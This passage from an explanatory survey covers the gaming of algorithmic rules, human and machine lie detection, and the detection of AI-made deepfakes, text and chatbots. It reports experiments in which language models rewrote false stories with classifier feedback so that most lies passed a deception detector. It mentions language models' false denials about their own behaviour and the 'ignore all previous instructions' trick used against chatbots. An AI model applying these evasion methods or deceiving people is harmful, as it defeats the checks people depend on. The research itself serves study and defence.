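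Huang and colleagues analyse a series of tests with rising rewards, where each test can promote people, demote them or leave them at the same level. They derive conditions, including small steps between levels, under which someone who only ever improves does better in the long run than someone who only ever games the tests. Under other rules, gaming does better and completely unqualified people reach very high levels. The first result also depends on people looking ahead, since someone who considers only the next test will still game it. Many decisions, such as whether to grant a single loan, have no later stages.

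### Hiding the rule or drawing it at random

Many institutions keep their rules secret, but this can go wrong even in the exam example. Suppose the examiners use the robust cutoff of 70 but don't announce it, and applicants believe it is 60. Qualified people between 60 and 70 see no need to raise their scores, so they fail. People between 50 and 60 pay to reach 60, and they fail too. Accuracy is 90%, no better than with a published cutoff of 60, and all the mistakes now fall on qualified people. The robust cutoff works only if qualified people know they have to clear it.

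*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who have to estimate a hidden rule from examples. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the decision-maker can lose considerable accuracy by keeping the rule secret, a loss it calls the *price of opacity*.

People may also respond to old rules, as university applicants do when they look up last year's cutoff. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) assume that people respond to a weighted average of past rules while the decision-maker is still learning which rule to use. They prove that, in the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by one of two factors. The first is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight people give to each rule relative to the one that followed it. If $\gamma = 0.9$, this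 factor is about ten, ignoring constants. The second is the largest number of different profiles that people can disguise as the same profile.

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker does not randomise and that some fixed rule would make no mistakes once everybody had responded to it. A decision-maker who knew that rule from the start could keep it unchanged, and secrecy would then do no harm, since past rules would be a perfect guide to the current one. Secrecy does harm when the decision-maker revises a hidden rule while people are still responding to earlier versions.

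Another option is to publish several rules and draw one at random for each person. Suppose a lender has time to check either savings or references, but not both, and qualified people pass both checks. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and faking either item costs 0.6. If the lender always checks savings, every unqualified applicant fakes savings and gains 0.4. If the lender flips a coin to choose the check, nobody fakes anything, because faking one item costs 0.6 for an average return of 0.5, and faking both costs 1.2 for a loan worth 1.

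In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) prove that the best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, because the decision-maker can always give one rule a probability of 100%. They give two conditions under which randomising is strictly better. The best fixed rule must still make mistakes after people respond to it, and there must be at least two equally good fixed rules that call for different responses, so that some people can't game both at once. They assume that everyone finds any given change to their features equally hard and cares only about the average payoff.

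The guarantee covers the best mixture, and a badly chosen one can be useless. If faking an item costs only 0.4, unqualified applicants will fake both for 0.8, and the coin flip catches nobody. The lender would do better to check savings 65% of the time. Faking savings alone then gains an applicant 0.25, compared with 0.2 for faking both, so applicants fake only savings and the lender catches 35% of them. The lender has to know what faking costs to find these odds. Randomising, the principle behind random audits, also means that two identical applicants can get different answers, which a bank or a court may find hard to defend.

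### Features that are costly to fake

Designers can also give less weight to whatever people can change easily. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, model a rule that pays $\beta$ for each unit of some behaviour. Changing the behaviour by $s$ units costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}cs^2$, so each further unit costs more than the last. The person gains most by choosing

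$$s = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

If everyone had the same $c$, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount and the designer could subtract it. But people differ in how easily they can game a rule, so the designer can't tell whether a high score reflects the quality they want or a talent for gaming. Björkegren and colleagues therefore estimate how $c$ varies between behaviours and people, then choose the weights that give the smallest error after everyone has responded.

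They compared this with standard methods in a simulation with three behaviours, using numbers that make gaming very damaging.

| Rule | Squared error on the training data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Standard, retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Standard, retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Retraining did not help, because each new rule was fitted to the way people had gamed the previous one. The weights swung back and forth, and the error was still above 1,000 after a thousand rounds. The robust rule looked by far the worst on the training data, so a designer who compared the rules only on past cases would have rejected it.

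Dropping every feature that people can fake can also make predictions worse, because such features often carry useful information. This happened in some of the researchers' simulations. Gaming can even help a programme identify the people it is meant to reach, if they are the ones who find the behaviour easiest to change.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that judge borrowers by how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app that paid rewards instead of making loans. The experiment ran in weekly rounds of three kinds:

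1. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment however they used their phones, which showed their normal behaviour.
2. In the next kind of week, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change it.
3. In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. The researchers randomly varied the characteristic, whether the app used a standard or a robust rule, and whether participants saw the formula.

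In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give an example of a formula they disclosed to participants. The offer was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent and another 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made. Participants also had a calculator with sliders to try out different amounts.

Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. The researchers estimated that a reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra outgoing texts a week but only about two extra calls. The robust rule for income therefore cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls. People also differed in their ability to game the rules, and someone at the 90th percentile could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

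The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased the error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it would result in an error only 9.3% higher than with the secret standard rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the robust rule was ahead by 19 cents, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.495).

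The experiment is good evidence that anticipating gaming can help, because the researchers assigned the rules at random and then measured what people did. It is weaker evidence of how well such rules work overall. In the control weeks, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so both kinds of rule were poor predictors before anyone gamed them. The stakes were also low, at about $10 a week, and no rule used more than three behaviours. An earlier version was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), but "robust" is more accurate than "manipulation-proof", since even the better rule lost accuracy when people could see it.

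Secrecy worked fairly well in this setting. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the secret rules rewarded, compared with 75.4% when participants saw the formula. People who dislike risk also have less reason to try gaming the rules when they don't know which behaviour will be rewarded. But the researchers had made the rules harder to learn by ensuring that nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later faced a secret rule for the same one. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly and share what they learn.

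The robust method can fail if the researchers misjudge how hard it is for people to game the rule. When they assumed too much variation in gaming ability, their model predicted behaviour worse than if they had assumed no gaming at all. Experiments to measure this difficulty are expensive, so they also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, a rule built on the guesses still recovered most of the benefit for income, but it made practically no difference for intelligence.

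### Credit, benefits and hiring

Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who studied an African digital lender's decisions for several months. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data and work out the algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The lender had not published its rule, but this only delayed him. A spammer does much the same when he tests messages from his own account until he knows what the filter lets through.

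In Colombia, both officials and applicants had a reason to game the score that the government used to decide who was poor enough for its social programmes. Local officials learned how the formula worked, and Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover estimated in 2011 that the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the country's health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people hiding their possessions and of families borrowing and lending children.

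A randomised experiment in Indonesia provides a milder example. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied what happened when the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census it used to target aid. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, but the researchers found no change in television sales, so people seem to have changed their answers and kept their televisions. That makes the score less accurate, but it means the rule did not push families to give up something they wanted.

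Job applicants adapt to algorithms even when they have never seen the rules. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite a 2025 study by Goergen and colleagues, who found that candidates present themselves as more analytical when they expect an algorithm to assess them. These candidates are guessing what the algorithm scores highly. If they guess wrong, the employer gets distorted answers, including from people who would have done better by being themselves.

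### Two traders and a pricing program

The best-documented case from financial markets involves two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, and a trading program run by Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers. The program quoted prices at which it would buy and sell shares and adjusted them after each trade. The trades in question ran from November 2007 to March 2008, according to the Finextra news article *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*.

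According to TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, the program's weakness was that it treated large and small trades alike. Suppose it raises its price by half a krone after every purchase, however small. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 kroner each, then ten lots of ten shares at prices that climb from 100.5 to 105, spending 110,275 kroner in total. If the program will now buy all 1,100 shares from him at 105, he receives 115,500 kroner and makes a profit of 5,225. The trick works best in rarely traded shares, because there are few other traders to correct the price.

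Larsen and Veiby made about $50,000 in this way from the shares of two shipping companies and an energy company. The program treated each purchase as a sign of demand, which is reasonable unless someone is buying shares to move the price. This is the adversarial version of Goodhart's law, with a price instead of a score. It is also a reliable win in the strict sense, because most of the traders' rounds of buying and selling made money.

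A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010. Veiby received a suspended sentence of 120 days and a fine of 165,000 kroner, and Larsen a suspended sentence of 90 days and a fine of 105,000 kroner. They won their appeal, and the prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court, as Finextra reported in *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

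According to the court's summary, the two traders had found the pattern independently. The majority held that their trading fell under the wording of the ban on market manipulation. It acquitted them anyway because they had acted openly and given no false information, and because the market seemed to accept such trading. In its view, they had reacted to an inefficiency in the market and had not in effect manipulated it.

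## Are people or machines better at catching lies, and can a prepared liar beat both?

Norway's Supreme Court acquitted the two traders partly because they had given no false information. A liar gives false information on purpose, and whoever judges the statement often has no way to check it. In most lie detection studies, volunteers tell truths and lies, and then other people or programs use only the statements to judge which are lies.

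### What people can do unaided

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) provides the standard estimate of how well people detect lies, combining results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges had no training or special aids and had to decide on the spot. They classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly, an average of 54%.

People, then, correctly judge 47% of lies to be lies (the hit rate) and wrongly judge 39% of true statements to be lies (the false alarm rate). About 55% of their accusations are correct when half of all statements are lies, but only about 12% are correct when one statement in ten is a lie.

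When half of all statements are lies, the same rates mean that people believe 57% of what they hear, a mild truth bias. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with *truth-default theory*, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. His colleague David Markowitz, quoted by Higley (2025) in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, adds that doubting everyone would take a lot of effort and strain relationships.

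Believing people also usually works in ordinary life, where most statements are honest. But the 54% figure is a balanced accuracy, so it would be just as low with a more realistic mix of truths and lies.

Experience does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, report that people who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else, and that individuals barely differ in this ability. An investigator with a reputation for spotting liars may have been lucky, or may have had better evidence to go on than the speaker's manner.

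### Weak cues or wrong beliefs

When researchers asked people in 58 countries how liars behave, the most common answer in 51 of them was about the eyes. Yet liars do not avoid eye contact any more than honest people do. Many psychologists therefore blamed poor lie detection on false beliefs, which training could correct. But liars and honest people may instead behave so similarly that even a perfectly informed judge would struggle to tell them apart.

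Hartwig and Bond compared the two explanations with a *lens model*, which splits the accuracy of a judgement into three factors:

$$r_{\text{acc}} = R_{\text{dec}} \times R_{\text{per}} \times G$$

$$0.21 \approx 0.36 \times 0.63 \times 0.93$$

All four quantities are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the correlation between judgments that someone is lying and whether they are. $R_{\text{dec}}$ measures how well a statistical combination of cues, such as hesitation or missing detail, predicts actual lies. $R_{\text{per}}$ measures how well such cues predict whether judges will think someone is lying. $G$ measures how closely the two predictions agree, and it would be low if people relied on the wrong cues.

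$G$ is already high, at 0.93, so relying on exactly the right cues would raise judges' accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they also used those cues with perfect consistency, their accuracy would reach 0.36, the most the cues allow. By comparison, in 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, the cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of 0.80, and people's accuracy was 0.56.

People apparently use better cues than they can name. Eye contact correlates only weakly with their judgements of who is lying (−0.15), although they say in surveys that it matters. A lack of detail in someone's story arouses much more suspicion (−0.37), and liars do give somewhat less detail (−0.20). Across 57 cues, the ones that make people suspicious tend to be the ones that accompany lying, but the cues are linked nearly three times as strongly to suspicion as to lying.

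Hartwig and Bond calculated $G$ from the other three numbers, assuming that whatever the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain about people's judgements. If the two are related as closely as is typical in other fields, $G$ falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, relying on exactly the right cues would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so weak cues remain the main problem.

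A more serious limitation is that the model includes only cues that researchers thought to measure. A program that examines thousands of words and phrases might find others.

### Better interviews and a simpler question

If the cues are weak, an interviewer can try to strengthen them. One approach is to make lying more mentally demanding, for example by asking for the events in reverse order, which should be harder for someone who is making them up. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite an earlier meta-analysis in which accuracy was 71% with interviews of this kind, compared with 56% with standard interviews.

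Another approach is to give the judge an easier question. In 2023, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues asked people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. Treating detailed statements as true and vague ones as false was 65–70% accurate, whereas people who judged honesty directly scored 50–52%. This *detailedness heuristic* uses a valid cue and stops worse ones from distracting judges.

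The heuristic worked less well on a different set of stories. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) found that true stories scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for detail than false ones, compared with 0.97 in one of the original studies. By the usual conversion, accuracy was about 56% instead of 69%. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the original statements may have been easier to judge because the interviewers had used techniques that draw out detail. If so, those techniques explain part of the heuristic's success, and it may help much less with a statement that someone has written alone.

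### How a program learns to spot lies

A text classifier for lies works much like a spam filter. Its designers usually proceed as follows:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Turn each statement into numbers. A simple method counts how often certain words and short phrases occur, while a language model can also represent meaning and word order.
3. Adjust the classifier's weights until its answers fit the labels as well as possible.
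4. Test it on statements that it did not see in training. In ten-fold cross-validation, the designers split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this until each part has served as the test.

The fourth step matters because a classifier can score well on its own training data by memorising it. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 25 years of research, covering 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets. The classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy on an equal mix of truths and lies, compared with 54% for unaided people.

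It is much closer to the results of other careful methods. Experts who score a transcript by hand against a list of criteria reach about 70%, and interviews designed to strengthen the cues reach 71%. Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70–75% for any method that relies on what people say. The lens model also predicts such a limit if the information isn't there.

More advanced programs have made little difference. Language models trained further (fine-tuned) on labelled truths and lies were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simpler statistical classifiers. General-purpose language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, were 1.2 points less accurate than those classifiers. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the comparison does not cover later models.

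The average of 74.4% may be misleading, because many of the labels are doubtful. Only 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, such as descriptions of an object or accounts of a staged crime. Another 38% told participants to lie or be truthful and trusted them to do it. In 26%, researchers inferred the labels, sometimes from the opinions of human raters. People can barely tell truth from lies, so a classifier trained on their opinions learns to reproduce unreliable judgments.

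Classifiers can also learn differences that have nothing to do with lying. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A classifier could do well on these reviews just by recognising how paid workers write.

### New topics and new speakers

Testing a classifier on a different dataset can expose such shortcuts, but researchers did this for only 24% of the classifiers. Accuracy was then a modest 4.7 percentage points lower on average, but there were some complete failures. Loconte and colleagues cite a classifier that recognised deceptive opinions but did no better than chance on deceptive intentions, and cues that did not carry over to another language.

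Miller, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model*, report a failure with soldiers in a US Army training exercise. Teams of five had to defuse simulated bombs, but two members of each team had secret instructions to sabotage the work and lie about it. After the mission, the organisers told the soldiers that they suspected sabotage, and a computer-generated interviewer asked everyone the same questions.

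The real answers were too few and too short to train a classifier, so Miller and colleagues had a language model invent answers from 1,000 imaginary soldiers. The best classifier was almost perfect at ranking liars above honest soldiers on the invented answers, but all the classifiers did much worse on the real ones. The highest accuracy, 48.7%, came from FranklinAsk, a commercial system whose maker employs some of the researchers. Since about 60% of the soldiers were loyal, calling everyone honest would have been more accurate.

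FranklinAsk flagged 70% of the saboteurs, but its reported scores imply that it also flagged about 65% of the loyal soldiers, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 52%. The soldiers' lies may still have been detectable, because no program had been trained on real answers. But the result shows that a high score on artificial lies can badly mislead a buyer.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

Anyone can ask a general-purpose language model whether a speaker is honest, without first collecting labelled lies. Markowitz and Levine (2025) tested this in 12 studies, reported in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*. They had gemini-1.5-flash judge recordings of people while playing a variety of imaginary judges, more than 19,000 in all.

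The model did best with people describing their feelings about friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and called 71.7% of the statements true. It judged more than three-quarters of the people interrogated about cheating to be lying. In one study, it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, a balanced accuracy of 52.7%. The setting changed how often the model judged people to be lying without making it much better at telling liars from honest people.

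A model that labels so many people as liars does very badly when most people are honest. At the rates just given, it would be right only 26% of the time if one person in ten were lying. Markowitz and Levine found an even lower accuracy, 15.9%, when they gave the model a set of interviews with a realistic share of liars. People score above 70% on these interviews.

Gemini-1.5-flash dates from 2024 and was a small, fast model even then. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) tested newer models and found that several, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, recognised truths well and lies poorly. It reports that, across eight models and 4,800 verdicts, models trained to reason step by step had less truth bias than other models but still more than people. There seem to be no comparable tests of models released in 2026, so today's best models may detect lies better than these did.

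### The polygraph

To detect lies, a polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood circulation while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in 2003 and judged that tests about a specific incident can separate liars from honest people at rates well above chance but far from perfectly. This judgment applied to people who had not been trained to beat the test, and most of the evidence came from laboratory studies.

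The median laboratory result was 0.86 on a measure called AUC, which is the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also calculated how a slightly better test, with an AUC of 0.90, would perform on 10,000 employees of whom ten were spies. If the examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, they would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If they set it to flag only about 40 innocent people, they would catch two spies.

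People can also deliberately alter the responses a polygraph records. The National Research Council was particularly concerned about spies, who have strong reasons to learn how and organisations that can train them.

### Stories rewritten to pass

A liar who submits a written statement doesn't need special training, because a language model can revise the statement. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how well this works against people and programs. They used an existing collection of stories. Some participants had written about a memorable event from the past six months and summarised it, while others had received only a summary and written about the event as if it had happened to them. The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,542 of the stories and kept 505 for the test, 243 true and 262 false.

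They compared four ways of judging the stories. Some people rated how truthful each story was, and others rated only how detailed it was. The other two methods were classifiers. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other was a much simpler model that counted 321 words and short phrases, ignoring their order.

In the first of two studies, the language model GPT-4-turbo rewrote the false stories to seem truthful to human readers, once with no further guidance and once with a finding from research on how liars write. The true stories stayed unchanged. Each of 981 people judged ten stories, and about three people judged each story.

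People who rated truthfulness directly did no better than chance, even on the original stories. After the unguided rewriting, they found the false stories slightly more believable than the true ones. People who rated detail could distinguish true from false original stories to some extent, but they could not do so reliably with either set of rewritten stories.

The classifiers held up much better. The simple one was 64% accurate on the original stories and 64–65% accurate after the rewriting. The fine-tuned one fell from 78% to 71% with unguided rewriting, but only to 77% with guided rewriting. At this stage, the simple classifier looked less accurate but harder to fool.

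That was because nobody had yet tried to fool it. In the second study, a newer model, GPT-4o, rewrote the false stories in two versions, one aimed at people rating detail and the other at the simple classifier. For the second version, GPT-4o received the classifier's truthfulness score for each story and information about which words mattered most. A new group of 302 people then rated the stories for detail. The table gives the AUC, here the probability that a detector rates a random true story above a random false one.

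| Detector | Original false stories | Rewritten to fool people | Rewritten to fool the simple classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People rating detail | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Simple classifier | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Each detector fell to chance when the rewriting targeted it, but did about as well as before when the rewriting targeted the other. Rewriting aimed at the simple classifier cut its accuracy from 64% to 51%. The classifier had flagged 80% of the original false stories. After the rewriting, it flagged 55% of the false stories and 54% of the true ones, so its flags no longer helped tell them apart.

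The loss for people is smaller than it sounds, because they were only slightly better than chance to begin with, and those who judged truthfulness directly were no better than chance. Kleinberg and colleagues also did not warn the judges that some stories might be rewritten, and judges who were warned might do better.

In other respects, the attack was weak. GPT-4o had a single attempt at each story and never saw the classifier's reaction to the result.

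The experiment also left the true stories unedited. In most versions, the rewritten false stories were much shorter than the true ones, so a program that looked for signs of machine editing might have caught many of them. Outside the experiment, such a program would also flag honest people who had used a language model to improve their writing.

### When the classifier is a better one

The experiment didn't test the fine-tuned classifier against stories rewritten to fool a machine, so it couldn't show whether the classifier's greater accuracy would protect it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a newer classifier that was 78% accurate on stories from the same collection. The study used stories that this classifier had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence.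 People and a language model, Llama 3.3, had up to ten attempts to reverse the verdict on a story without changing its meaning, and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt.

| Share of attempts to reverse a verdict that succeeded | People | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Making a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Making a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The language model therefore got nine in ten lies past a classifier that had classified every one with high confidence. Pfründer and colleagues think the model removes signs of lying throughout a text but can't add them. People changed the text in opposite directions depending on the task. For example, they used fewer words about thinking to sound truthful and more to sound deceptive. This fits Hartwig and Bond's view that people have a fair idea of how lies differ from truths, even if they can't put it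 into words.

Rewording a lie was often enough to get it past the detector. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase the lies and didn't mention deception, 35.4% passed, so an interpreter or a clerk who summarises a statement could change the verdict by accident. When the model tried to make the lies sound true, 53.8% passed at the first attempt, so a liar with only one chance and no access to the detector has a good chance of success.

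After the language model's attack, the classifier still usually gave rewritten truths a higher truth score than rewritten lies, with an AUC of 0.77. An operator could catch more of the lies by requiring a higher score, but would also flag more people who were telling the truth. The share of truthful people flagged would probably be higher in practice than in this experiment, which included only truths that the classifier had recognised easily.

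### Using more than one detector

Rewriting statements to fool people barely reduced the simple classifier's accuracy, and vice versa, so an organisation might use both people and the classifier. Suppose two detectors each flag 70% of lies and 30% of truths, their errors are independent, and the organisation investigates any statement that either one flags. A detector that a liar has beaten still flags that liar 30% of the time, as often as it flags an honest person.

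| | Lies investigated | Truths investigated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liar beats neither detector | 91% | 51% |
| Liar beats one | 79% | 51% |
| Liar beats both | 51% | 51% |

A liar who beat a single detector would be no more likely to be investigated than an honest person. With two detectors, if the organisation investigates anyone flagged by either, the liar has to beat both to reduce the risk to that level, but the organisation also has to investigate half of all honest people. Investigating only people flagged by both would reduce that to 9%, but a liar who had beaten one detector would then be investigated only 21% of the time.

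Real detectors that read the same text are unlikely to be independent, and a liar who knows about both can prepare for both. Kleinberg and colleagues did not try rewriting a story to fool people and the classifier at once. One hint that this might be harder is that the versions meant to fool people used rarer words than those meant to fool the classifier. Still, a language model might find wording that fools both, especially with several attempts.

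A second detector would probably add more if it used different evidence. Someone who has polished a written account may still have to answer unexpected questions about it, and any details a language model added can turn out to be false. Combining a program's verdict with a person's opinion is less promising, because people often override good advice. According to PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, people using a 90% accurate detector were right only 76% of the time.

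### Where each has the advantage

The fairest comparison uses the same statements for people and machines. On Kleinberg and colleagues' original stories, the fine-tuned classifier was right 78% of the time, people who rated detail about 56%, and people who rated truthfulness about half. Alicia von Schenk and colleagues likewise found that a classifier was right 67% of the time and unaided judges 46%. Machines are clearly better than people at judging written statements that resemble their training data and that nobody has prepared to fool them. However, the classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled examples, and the people had seen none.

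A classifier is a poor basis for accusing anyone when lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies and a program correctly classifies 74.4% of both lies and truths, it flags 37 lies and 243 truths, so only 13% of the flagged statements are lies. Such a program could still help decide which hotel reviews to check first, where a false alarm does little harm.

People do best when they can shape the conversation. The results above 70% come from interviews designed to bring out differences between liars and honest people, not from a special talent for reading faces. Markowitz and Levine's model did far worse than people on such interviews, but they tested only one, older model. A program trained on interviews like these might do much better.

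A prepared liar can beat either people or machines. The evidence is strongest for written statements and language models, and it is stronger for classifiers than for people, who are less accurate to begin with. No one has tested whether one rewritten statement can beat both at once.

This evidence comes mainly from people who lie because a researcher has asked them to and who rarely lose anything if they are caught. About 64% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed dealt with outright inventions, whereas everyday liars more often hide a false detail in a true story, which gives a detector less to find.

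Higher stakes could help a detector if fear makes liars careless, but they also affect honest people. Bond and DePaulo found that people seem more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an innocent suspect may look like a liar. Liars with a lot at stake also have more reason to prepare than volunteers in a study do.

Studies of real cases are inconclusive because researchers rarely know for certain who lied. If they label court testimony by the verdict, for instance, a classifier that agrees with the labels has learned to predict verdicts, including mistaken ones. Studies with verified labels mostly use mock crimes and similar tasks, so an accuracy of 75% in one of them is weak evidence of how accurate lie detection would be with a fraud suspect who has spent a month preparing with a language model.

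## Can deception produced by AI be detected?

Deception produced by AI includes videos of events that never happened, chatbots that pass for people, and language models' false denials about their own behaviour. It doesn't include a false story that a fraud suspect polishes with a language model, because the lie is still his own.

### Fake pictures, voices and videos

*Deepfakes* are AI-generated media designed to look real. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time, about as often as when they judge human lies. The 95% confidence interval (48.9% to 62.1%) includes 50%, so they may have been guessing. A measure based on odds ratios in the same analysis puts accuracy at 39%, which would mean that people are wrong more often than right.

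People's average accuracy was 62.1% for audio, 57.3% for video, 53.2% for images and 52.0% for text, but these estimates are too uncertain to show which medium is hardest to judge. People did better, with 65.1% accuracy, clearly above chance, when they had help such as practice with feedback, support from an AI system or software that exaggerates the flaws in a fake. The search for papers ended in October 2024, so the results don't cover newer generators.

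### Experience with AI writing

In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed 403 people in Japan eight comments on public policy, seven of them written by different language models. The participants were poor at identifying which comments were written by AI. A classifier based on function words, parts of speech and phrase patterns was 99.8% accurate on the full collection of 450 comments.

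Some people are much better than others at detecting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge articles from American newspapers and magazines alongside AI-written articles with the same titles. Four readers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones. They were practically guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% of the human ones.

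These five then judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about just one. They looked for words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Paraphrasing the AI articles didn't fool them. However, one of the five did badly on a new model, OpenAI's o1-pro, even though the panel as a whole did not. That reader caught only 5 of 30 o1-pro articles, and none of another 30 that the model had "humanized" to evade detection.

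Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers to questions about a story. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or the newer GPT-5. Some participants picked the answer they thought was the AI's, and others the one they thought was the person's. The same two models also judged the answers. The table gives each group's sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing and negative for judges who tend to pick the wrong answer.

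| Judges and answers | Picking the AI answer | Picking the human answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's, but the answers still differed from human ones. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source in 98.3% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of pairs with GPT-5, so the text contained evidence that people used poorly.

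Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but no better when asked for the human answer or when judging GPT-4. Ordinary chatbot use may teach people less than the writing and editing that Russell and colleagues' best readers did. Those readers also had whole articles to judge.

### Chatbots that pass for people

In a Turing test, the judge can ask questions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose it as the person.

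| System | Time limit | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The instructions described the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. This persona made a large difference, so the result depends on the instructions as well as the model. Judges could not identify the AI systems even when given three times as long, although GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses is only marginally significant.

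If judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so its messages must have differed from human ones in ways that the judges noticed and misread. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does.

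How often the judges used chatbots did not predict their accuracy. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried a standard trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics may work, or better judges may be more likely to try them. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, pay for correct answers or let judges practise with feedback, so a trained judge might do considerably better.

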